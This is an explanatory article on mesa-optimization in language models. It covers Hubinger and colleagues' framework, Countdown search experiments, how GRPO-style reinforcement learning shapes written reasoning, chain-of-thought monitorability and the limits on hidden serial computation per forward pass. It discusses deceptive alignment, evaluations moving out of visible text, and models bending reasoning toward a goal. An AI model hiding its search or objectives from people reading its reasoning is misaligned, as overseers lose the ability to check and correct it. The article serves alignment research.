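# Learned optimization in visible chain of thought and in latent reasoning

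## What a learned optimizer is and where one could run

A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained model that searches among candidates for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the model. The candidates may be chess moves, plans, steps of a proof or whole answers. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), using *mesa*, Greek for "below", as the opposite of *meta*. They were writing about neural networks in general, and expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

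Language models that write out their reasoning before answering have since given the idea a more definite setting. Such a model can try options one after another in plain words that anyone can follow, and it can also compare them in the numerical computation behind each word, which nobody can read without special tools. Anyone who wants to supervise a model by reading what it writes needs to know how much of the search happens in the text and how much in the computation.

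### Two optimizers and two objectives

Programmers choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine what it computes, step by step to improve that score. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the base optimizer and the score the base objective. If the trained network runs a search of its own, it is a second optimizer, and the criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whichever criterion happened to bring good scores during training, not one that a programmer wrote.

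The definition is about what happens inside a system, so good results alone never prove that a model is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching and the cap does none. Most image classifiers also do their task without searching. The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, if it runs an optimization process at all, and not to a small agent inside it. Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that the paper had settled on a mechanistic definition. The paper acknowledges that no general and precise definition exists, which makes it hard to judge whether a given network qualifies.

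The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing, as long as they favor the same behavior on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door happens to be red. Training rewards reaching a door, but an agent that aims for anything red earns the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, this agent navigates skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors. This is more dangerous than plain incompetence because the agent is still capable but uses its abilities to pursue the wrong objective.

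Hubinger and colleagues use "pseudo-alignment" for agreement between the base objective and the mesa-objective that holds only on the training data, and "inner alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the two. Outer alignment is the separate problem of making the base objective match what the programmers intended. In the standard analogy, evolution selected humans for leaving offspring, but humans pursue pleasure, love and curiosity and, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, use contraception. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the analogy does not hold up under close scrutiny. They worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer models the base objective well enough to score highly on it as a means to some other end. Good behaviour in training is then no evidence about the mesa-objective, so an observer would have to find the objective itself.

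### Tokens, activations and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce one token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of computing stages called layers. One such run is a forward pass. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual description, in which the model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and each layer in turn changes the vectors. After the last layer, the model writes the token whose own vector is nearest to the result. The vectors that the layers compute along the way are called activations. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and other units transform the vector at the current position.

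The next forward pass processes the new token along with all the text before it. Later passes can also look up activations from earlier positions, but only the written token starts again at the first layer. A chain of thought is text that the model writes for itself before its answer or action. It needs no special machinery. The software developer Armin Ronacher writes on his blog that reasoning traces "really are just text". Latent reasoning is multi-step reasoning that stays in the activations.

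Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for what it produces. The model writes many responses, a program or a person scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning only the final result counts. *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026), for instance, uses this rule for an arithmetic puzzle:

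$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0.1 & \text{if it is incorrect but properly formatted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer. Thirty lines of failed attempts carry no penalty, and a lucky guess receives the same reward as a careful derivation.

### Four parts of a search

An optimizer in Hubinger's sense generates candidates, evaluates them against an objective, and uses the evaluation to select one to pursue or output.

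The parts are easy to tell apart in Countdown, the puzzle in that reward rule. It comes from a television game in which players add, subtract, multiply and divide given numbers to reach a target, using each number at most once. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) uses it in reinforcement learning experiments because it requires planning and search in a space small enough to analyse. Suppose the target is 62 and the numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 9, all of which must be used. One solution is 8 × 9 = 72, 5 × 2 = 10, 72 − 10 = 62. Another is 5 × 8 = 40, 40 − 9 = 31, 31 × 2 = 62.

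Each step replaces two numbers with one. Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair allows six operations if both orders of subtraction and division count, so there are 36 possible first steps. The remaining three numbers allow 18 possible second steps, and the last two allow 6, for a total of 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 sequences. Alliot (2015), in *(The Final) Countdown*, counts only one order of subtraction and division, which gives a maximum of n!(n−1)!2ⁿ⁻¹ sequences for n numbers. That is 1,152 for four numbers and 2,764,800 for the six used in the television game. Both counts treat 8 × 9 followed by 5 × 2 as different from 5 × 2 followed by 8 × 9, so the number of distinct expressions is smaller.

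**Generating** means producing a step such as 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 2, 5 and 72 on the table.

**Evaluating** can mean testing whether the last number equals 62, or estimating how promising an unfinished state is. One estimate used in *Stream of Search (SoS)* by Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) adds up the remaining numbers and measures the distance to the target. The state 2, 5, 72 adds up to 79 and misses by 17. Multiplying 5 by 9 instead leaves 2, 8 and 45, which add up to 55 and miss by only 7. The second state therefore scores better, even though 62 can't be reached from it and the closest possible result is 45 + 2 × 8 = 61. A search with the right objective can still go wrong if it evaluates states badly.

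**The objective** is what the evaluation measures against, here reaching 62 within the rules. If the target changes to 61, the method for generating steps can stay the same, but 5 × 9 + 8 × 2 becomes a correct answer. A careless reward can misspecify the objective. For example, a grading program that checked only the value of the final expression would give full marks to 8 × 8 − 2, which uses the 8 twice. A model trained on such grades could pursue the base objective perfectly and still break the puzzle's rules.

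**Selecting** means choosing which state to continue from, when to abandon a branch and return to an earlier one, and when to stop and answer.

### Searching at run time and learning answers in advance

A model could also output 8 × 9 − 5 × 2 without comparing it to anything. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguishes two ways of finding an answer. Direct optimization works out a response to each problem as it comes, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves and picks the best. Amortized optimization does the work beforehand by training a function that maps problems straight to solutions. A new problem then takes only one evaluation of that function, which needs little compute. The *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* describes these methods as learning to predict solutions to similar, recurring problems, and credits them with speeding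 up some computations by many orders of magnitude.

The difference matters for safety because a direct optimizer with enough computing power can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before. An amortized optimizer is only as good as its generalization from past solutions, so Millidge expects it to stay closer to its previous behaviour. His direct optimizer is nearly the same as Hubinger's optimizer. In his terms, the question of learned optimization is whether training an amortized function can create a direct optimizer inside it.

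Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of when that would pay. They measure optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities; singling out one of 3,888 sequences takes just under 12. Suppose a task has N different instances, each of which needs its own policy, and training can apply P bits in total. Installing a search that does x bits of work at run time uses up f(x) of them. The rest has to spread over all N instances, whereas the run-time search can put all its effort into the instance in front of it. Training then favours

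$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right)$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second does not, so varied tasks favour run-time search. If f is smooth and gets steeper as x increases, the best x is where f′(x) = N. Installing more search is worthwhile until one further bit of it requires N bits of training. The paper calls this a sketch that rests on many questionable simplifications, and Countdown violates one of them because its instances share most of their structure.

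The same paper describes two pressures that matter more for language models. A penalty on computing time favors heuristics learned in training over search at run time. The ability to store and recall intermediate results favors search, because the search need not finish before the first output. Hubinger and colleagues were thinking of recurrent networks, but a chain of thought also lets a language model store and recall intermediate results.

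Millidge distinguished mesa-optimizers that form within one forward pass from those that form across several passes, linked by the tokens the model writes. He thought powerful single-pass mesa-optimizers would be hard to build in networks with a fixed number of layers, and he saw chain-of-thought prompting as a very basic form of direct optimization. He said he was fairly uncertain about his views on mesa-optimizers.

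Most practical systems mix the two methods. In AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a learned network proposes moves and estimates positions, and a tree search builds on its suggestions. A language model solving Countdown in writing can work similarly. If it tries 8 × 9 first and never tries 2 − 9, something it learned in training has already ruled out some options. A written search can therefore be genuine but contain only part of the optimization.

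Experiments on the puzzle show how much the mixture matters. Gandhi and colleagues trained one model on full records of search, including dead ends, and another on solutions alone. The first solved 51.27% of problems with unseen inputs and the second 25.73%. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, with equal computation at run time, and the solutions-only model did better at Countdown but worse at Sudoku. The results are compatible because the solutions-only model in the second study was also part of a search: it made many attempts at each puzzle, an outside checker evaluated and selected among them, and the puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

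### A search without a search module

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that a learned optimizer need not be a separate search routine somewhere in the network. Its example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation instead of running a tree search. The essay predicts that neural networks will work similarly, using a messy stack of heuristics that borrows pieces from several search methods.

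Its main reason is that a network has limited space for search. A network that used its n layers for n steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used them for heuristics, and a network that cannot run the same layer twice would need a separate copy of the search procedure for each step. The essay adds that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, has a rating of 3055 without its tree search, above the best human players. It concedes that either refined heuristics or a hidden simulation of moves could explain this. On this view, mesa-optimization is a matter of degree, and current models already do some of it.

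Readers of the essay replied with experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In these experiments, the networks learn from examples in their input much as if they were internally running gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. In one experiment, researchers could recover the solution to a regression problem from the activations, apparently more accurately in later layers. This looks like step-by-step refinement within a forward pass, though the essay's defenders found the evidence inconclusive. The essay also concedes that the whole question would be open again for architectures with more recurrence.

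The objection is stronger against the idea of a single distinct module than against the division into four parts, because the parts are jobs rather than components. It does show that the jobs can be hard to separate. A heuristic that proposes only good steps does some of the evaluating while generating, which leaves no separate comparison step to find.

### Where each part could be

Gandhi and colleagues created the search records they trained their model on, so they had to decide in advance where each part would go. Their list of search operations is more detailed than the four parts, but the operations are easy to group under them.

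| Part | In the puzzle | Written out in Gandhi and colleagues' records | Left implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 8 × 9 = 72 leaves 2, 5 and 72 | The current state | – |
| Evaluating | Is this 62? Is this state promising? | The check against the goal | Heuristics and the values of states |
| Objective | Reach 62 within the rules | The goal state | – |
| Selecting | Continue, go back or stop | Order of exploration, backtracking | Discarding of unpromising branches |

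The division between the steps a model writes out and those it computes internally can change. Qin and colleagues shortened their search records by leaving out one intermediate step, and the model trained on the shorter records did better than the one trained to write out every step.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't specify which parts of an optimizer run in the written text and which run in the activations, and a single part can be split between the two. Lee and colleagues trained a model on Countdown with rewards for a correct answer and for the right format. Given 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, the model writes out one combination after another, marks each failure "(not 28)" and finally writes "(this works)". It writes the result of each check in the text, but the comparison that produces the result happens in the activations, where 33 of the model's 576 attention heads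 attend to the target number in the prompt. Switching off as few as three of these heads disables the check, but so does switching off other small sets, so the three are only part of the mechanism.

Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the search uses it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Countdown records with explicit backtracking. A simple classifier could predict from the model's activations whether the final answer would be correct, scoring about 0.94 by the end of the reasoning, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But pushing the activations in the directions associated with correctness did not reliably improve the model's reasoning. Lee and colleagues could steer their model with a similar technique, but this changed its verdict, so that it reported a solution it had not found.

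Each of the optimizer's four parts (the objective, generating, evaluating and selecting) could be in the text, in the activations, or divided between them. A part is in the text if later steps depend on the words that express it, and in the activations if the computation that performs it runs there, whether or not any words report the result.

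## How reinforcement learning produces search in written reasoning

A language model first learns by imitation. It trains on a vast amount of text, learning to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model can already write something like the reasoning in a textbook or a web forum. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for right answers. Over thousands of training steps, the written reasoning of some models changes from a single line of argument into a search, in which the model checks its work and returns to earlier points.

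### One training step

Take a question x. The model, written π with parameters θ, produces a reasoning text z and then an answer y, drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A checker compares y with the correct answer and returns a score R. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define the goal of training as the highest possible expected score. With reasoning and answer written separately, this is

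$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[R\right]$$

To raise J, the algorithm has to find out how a small change in the parameters would change it. The parameters affect only the probabilities of the responses, because the checker is a separate program. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z,y|x)\right]$$

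In practice the algorithm samples a response, scores it and moves the weights a little way along R·∇log π(z,y|x), which is the direction that makes this response more likely. The logarithm splits into one term per token:

$$\log \pi_\theta(z,y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(z_t|x,z_{<t}) + \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t|x,z,y_{<t})$$

R multiplies every term. Within a single response, the decisive step, the wrong turn before it and the "hmm" in between all carry the same R. The differences come out over many responses. At a given point in the text, the average push on a possible next token depends on

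$$A(z_t) = \mathbb{E}[R\,|\,x,z_{<t},z_t] - \mathbb{E}[R\,|\,x,z_{<t}]$$

A token's advantage is the expected score once the model has written it, minus the expected score just before. Suppose that at some point the model writes "so" 90% of the time and "wait" 10% of the time. It gets the answer right 30% of the time after "so" and 60% of the time after "wait". The average is 33%, so "wait" is 27 points above it and "so" is 3 points below. Training therefore makes "wait" more common.

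These formulas don't refer to what the words mean. "Wait" might introduce a correct recalculation or a false statement that happens to push later forward passes toward the right answer. Both get the same reinforcement if they raise the expected score equally, so truth and readability matter only as far as they help the score. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on any particular sentence, since a useless token can remain if it doesn't lower the score.

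### Grading responses against each other

With scores of 0 and 1, the plain rule learns only from successes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which also learns from failures. The model writes a group of G responses to the same question, and the algorithm converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

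Suppose the model tries the puzzle from the previous section (reach 62 from 2, 5, 8 and 9) four times and succeeds once. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two successes, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all four responses fail, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the puzzle in that step.

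DeepSeek used groups of 16 responses. If only one response in a group succeeds, it gets an advantage of 3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. Successes are reinforced most strongly when they are rare, but the group must contain at least one for this to happen.

The advantage then enters a longer formula, in which ρ is the probability of a response under the current parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote it:

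$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

Clipping limits how far one batch can move the model. With ε = 0.2, for example, once a correct response has become 1.2 times as likely, making it even more likely no longer increases the objective. DeepSeek used a far wider limit of 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of its R1 model, explaining that a low limit cuts off the updates for many tokens.

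The last term penalizes distance from a reference model, an earlier version of the model in training. Apart from a reward for putting the reasoning between designated tags, it is the only part of the formula that concerns the wording itself, because it pulls the text toward what the earlier version would have written. The pull was weak because DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

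### A written search, line by line

A successful response to the 62 puzzle could look like this:

| Written text | Part of the optimizer in words |
|---|---|
| The target is 62. The numbers are 2, 5, 8 and 9. | Objective |
| 5 × 9 = 45, which leaves 2, 8 and 45. | Generating |
| 8 × 2 = 16, and 45 + 16 = 61. | Generating |
| That is not 62. | Evaluating |
| Go back to the start. | Selecting |
| 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 2, 5 and 72. | Generating |
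| This looks promising. | Evaluating, but only the verdict |
| 5 × 2 = 10, and 72 − 10 = 62. | Generating |
| That is 62, and each number appears once. | Evaluating |
| Answer: 8 × 9 − 5 × 2. | Selecting |

All four parts appear in the text, but not completely. After the model writes "This looks", one forward pass computes the probabilities of "promising", "hopeless" and every other token. The model must make any comparison of 2, 5 and 72 with the target in its activations by the end of that pass. The word "promising" gives later steps the verdict but not the reason. A line such as "72 is 10 too many, and 5 × 2 is 10" would have put the reason in the text too.

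The trace also doesn't show why the model tried 5 × 9 first, or why it went back to the start instead of to the state 2, 8, 45. The first line repeats the target from the question, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the target in its judgements, since a model that aimed at whatever the checker accepts could write the same ten lines.

If this response is the only correct one in its group, GRPO makes all ten lines more likely, including the failed branch that ended at 61. Over many responses, leaving a failed branch leads to a reward more often than stopping there with a wrong answer, so the model learns to backtrack more often. But the sentence "This looks promising" can disappear without lowering the score if the model can judge the branch just as well in its activations without writing it.

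### Training that turns reasoning into search

At first, researchers taught models to search by showing them examples. Gandhi and colleagues trained the 250-million-parameter model behind the 51.27% result from scratch on 500,000 search records. Twelve versions of two standard search programs produced the records, and only 57% of the records reached the target. In one record, the program has to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, and it tries 31 operations before it succeeds, although any solution takes only three.

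Gandhi and colleagues then continued training on outcomes, in two ways. In the first, the model wrote solutions and the researchers trained it further on 100,000 correct ones, repeating the process until performance stopped improving after three rounds. This added about 5 percentage points on puzzles with new inputs. The second was reinforcement learning with a reward based on correctness and length, which added about 6 points. The improved models solved about 36% of 10,000 puzzles that the search programs had left unsolved in the training data, and about 4% of another 10,000 that none of the programs could solve. After reinforcement learning, the model's search resembled those of the programs less than before, so training had changed a way of searching that the researchers had originally supplied.

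DeepSeek left out the demonstrations and applied GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. It prompted the model to write its reasoning and then an answer, without specifying what the reasoning should contain. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. On the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

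Over the training, the reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Three people at DeepSeek listed reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "retry" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold. The model almost never wrote "wait" early on, wrote it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and wrote it frequently after step 8,000. In one response, it interrupts its work on an equation to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

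These counts are weaker evidence of search than the accuracy figures are of improvement. Longer responses contain more words of every kind, and DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, close to the point where the use of "wait" rose sharply. A model can also write "wait" without reconsidering anything. Still, the model's responses came to include checks and alternative approaches while its accuracy rose, although no separate round of training had shown it how to check its work.

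R1-Zero's training also provided evidence that rewarding outcomes does little for readability, since the model's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one response. For R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning examples, had people rewrite some in a conversational style and used a language model to rewrite more. It also added a reward for the share of words in the right language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward slightly lowered performance on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek notes that the vivid first-person reasoning in R1 mostly reflects these design choices. Phrases such as "I should check this" are therefore partly a style that annotators chose.

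*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* reports a smaller experiment that examined the search behaviours one by one. It compared two base models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. A classifier built on another language model detected more verification and backtracking as Qwen's scores rose, but little of either in Llama throughout training.

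Later in the same training, Qwen stopped writing out evaluations such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". It just listed one attempt after another until it found a correct one. The candidates in its search were still in the text, but the evaluation had moved out of it. The researchers don't describe any penalty on written evaluations that would explain the change.

### Creating search or selecting it

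Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen's base model checked its work and backtracked far more often than Llama's. This leaves open whether the training creates search or selects and strengthens what a base model can already do.

The Countdown comparison tested this by giving Llama the missing habits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote examples that contained backtracking, alone or together with other behaviours, and Llama was trained briefly on these before the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen or did better. Examples with wrong answers but the right behaviours worked just as well. Examples with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30 to 35%, so extra length alone didn't explain the gain. Training Llama on another 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text rich in these behaviours also brought it up to Qwen's level, while a similar set with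 few of them helped little.

When the examples showed all four behaviours that the researchers had defined, reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. This looks like selection, and the researchers say that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that occur in successful attempts. The group advantages in GRPO imply the same, since a group with no successful attempts produces no signal.

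Yue and colleagues give the best-known argument for selection. They measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A hypothetical base model solves each problem in a set 2% of the time, while a trained model always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model leads by 80% to 2%. With 128 attempts, the trained model still solves 80% of the problems, while the base model solves 92%.

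Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in models trained for mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Other trained models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on a competition benchmark but still fell behind as k grew. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models produced. They conclude that training made good reasoning easier to sample but added no new kinds of reasoning, and that it narrowed the range of problems a model could solve at all.

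Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 questions in less than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of these at least one response contained valid reasoning. The same was true for 5 of 6 questions on the competition benchmark, not counting one unclear case. Some of the base model's correct responses were long and reflective, much like those of a reasoning model.

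DeepSeek's paper supports both sides. Its main text describes sophisticated reasoning as emerging through reinforcement learning. But according to an appendix, the base model had been trained on a large amount of mathematical and programming text containing reasoning, so it could generate plausible candidates from which reinforcement learning could "identify and optimize high-quality outputs". DeepSeek also noticed that web pages in the training data contained many answers by OpenAI's models. Although R1-Zero was given no purpose-made demonstrations before reinforcement learning, its base model had already been trained on text that contained demonstrations.

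The selection view has limits. Yue and colleagues mostly studied models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and fairly narrow training data. They limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training or repeated interaction with an environment might go beyond selection. They also note that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would contain a correct solution. Whether an ability is "already in the base model" is therefore a matter of degree, and a response that appears once in 1,000 attempts is far from a usable ability.

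*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the opposite claim in its title, which ends "Beyond the Base Model". The advantage formula suggests how a curriculum, an ordering of problems from easy to hard, could achieve this. The model learns nothing from a hard problem while every attempt fails. Training on easier problems may raise its success rate on the hard one from practically zero to one in 16, after which the hard problem provides a strong training signal. Each step selects among responses that the model can already produce, but a long series of steps could produce a model very different from the base model.

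Reinforcement learning can turn a generator of candidates into an optimizer in Hubinger's sense, even if training only selects among habits the model learned from human writing. A base model that needs 128 attempts depends on an outside checker to evaluate them and select the right one. A trained model that tries several approaches in one response, rejects the failures and gives one answer does the evaluation and selection itself.

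### What the written search means for alignment

One hopeful reading of these results is that if goals and plans are in the text, people can read and correct them. Tamera Lanham has argued along these lines for externalized reasoning, in which a model thinks in text that others can oversee. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini have made a related case for language agents, programs that use a language model to act on goals and plans written in ordinary language. Editing a sentence could be enough to change such an agent's goal. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring only actions and final outputs.

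Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that written reasoning might stay honest if training scores only the outcome, because nothing in that training directly rewards a model for keeping bad aims out of the text. The update rule supports this argument. A sentence that reveals a bad aim and a sentence that conceals it are reinforced or discouraged equally if they lead to the same score. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its early model o1-preview from users partly to keep it free of pressure to look presentable, because penalties on the text itself would end this equal treatment.

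But the symmetry also means training gives the model no incentive to reveal anything. Pachocki himself makes the related point that a model need not write down misaligned tendencies that work without the chain of thought.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, considers the same training dangerous because he thinks rewarding whole chains of thought by their outcome trains the kind of optimizer that people had feared. A base model imitates human reasoning, whatever that reasoning was for. Outcome training instead selects reasoning by a single criterion, so any habit that finds higher-scoring answers grows stronger, whether or not a person would reason that way. When the problems are many and varied, this is close to the situation in which Hubinger and colleagues expected training to favour search at run time. The reward also does not determine the mesa-objective, just as it did not for the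 agent in the maze with red doors.

Pachocki partly agrees. He warns that a model whose thoughts are generally well aligned can learn, with enough training on very hard objectives, to bend those thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal. He believes recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably included an example of this. Such reasoning could remain fluent and readable, so an overseer would have to notice that the model had chosen its conclusion before reasoning toward it.

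R1-Zero and Qwen wrote out much of the search they developed, including failed attempts that a polished answer would have left out, which favours Lanham's approach. But Qwen's evaluations later disappeared from the text although nobody had set out to remove them, which favours Demski's. The experiments offer little evidence either way about the objective, because every Countdown puzzle and examination question states its goal in the prompt. Neither DeepSeek's training nor the Countdown studies tested whether a model given a vague assignment would write down what it had decided counts as success.

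## How much search fits in one forward pass

Qwen stopped writing down evaluations such as "280 which is too high" and still solved its puzzles, presumably because it could compare two numbers without writing out the comparison. Whether a model could also stop writing down its candidates and run the whole search unseen depends on how much work one forward pass can do. The transformer's design particularly limits long chains of steps in which each step needs the previous step's result.

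### Why long chains pass through the text

Each layer of a transformer takes as input the vectors the layer below produced at the same position and at earlier ones, so information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not down to a lower layer.

Suppose a model with 100 layers is solving a Countdown puzzle and works out 5 × 9 = 45 in layer 40. Any step that uses the 45 has to run in layer 41 or higher, whether it happens at the same position or 500 tokens later. If the model gets the 45 only in layer 100, no layers remain for a further step. If the model writes "45", the next forward pass feeds that token into layer 1, and the next step can use all 100 layers. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that writing tokens is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

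The longest chain of dependent steps in one forward pass of a model with L layers is about L, however long the prompt is. If the model writes T tokens, the longest chain grows to about L·T. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is up to a million steps, compared with 100 for a model that answers immediately.

In visible chain of thought, the model can return results to its first layer only through the tokens it writes. A token from a vocabulary of 151,936 can carry at most about 17 bits, while the activations at a single position and layer can be thousands of numbers. Later positions can still read those activations, but only in layers above the one that produced them. The text therefore has to include whatever the next long computation depends on, but it can omit much of the detail.

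### How deep one pass is

Counting layers is only a rough measure, since a layer performs many operations. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a finer one in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break the network into simple operations on at most two numbers and define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of these operations between two points that people can read, such as written tokens.

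Operations that can run in parallel count as one step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the two pairs can be added at the same time, and adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output takes 9 steps. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a simple function (2 steps). The second multiplies, adds four products and applies the function (4 steps). The output layer multiplies and adds four products (3 steps).

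For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth of between 4,490 and 11,662 steps. The bound for the largest model is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text raises the bound by only 20 steps. More parameters don't necessarily mean a higher bound. The researchers' automatic calculator gave 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

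Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17)$$

Here d is the length of the activation vectors and S is the length of the text. A model with 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, reading a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 operations. Most of these operations are additions inside large matrix multiplications, so the model can't necessarily take 8,600 steps of reasoning in one pass.

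Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly in recent years, and developers have instead made models write more. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) give a higher bound of 21,235 for one Gemma 4 model, but they used different counting rules and the automatic calculator, which overestimated the depth of the Gemma 3 models by about 28%. Architecture matters more than these differences. Recurrent layers pass a state from one token to the next without writing it down, so the hidden chain can grow with the length of the text. Looped layers also add depth.

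### What the theorems prove

Computer scientists have studied what a transformer of fixed depth can compute as its input gets longer by comparing it with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length. These circuits can do a lot of work in parallel but very little in sequence.

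Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much written steps extend this range.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Adding numbers modulo 7 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory | No known problem for which these steps help |
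| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can do | Tracking five objects through n shuffles |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Deciding whether one-way streets connect two places |

The limits in the first two rows matter only if certain classes of problems are different, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified way of normalizing the activations.

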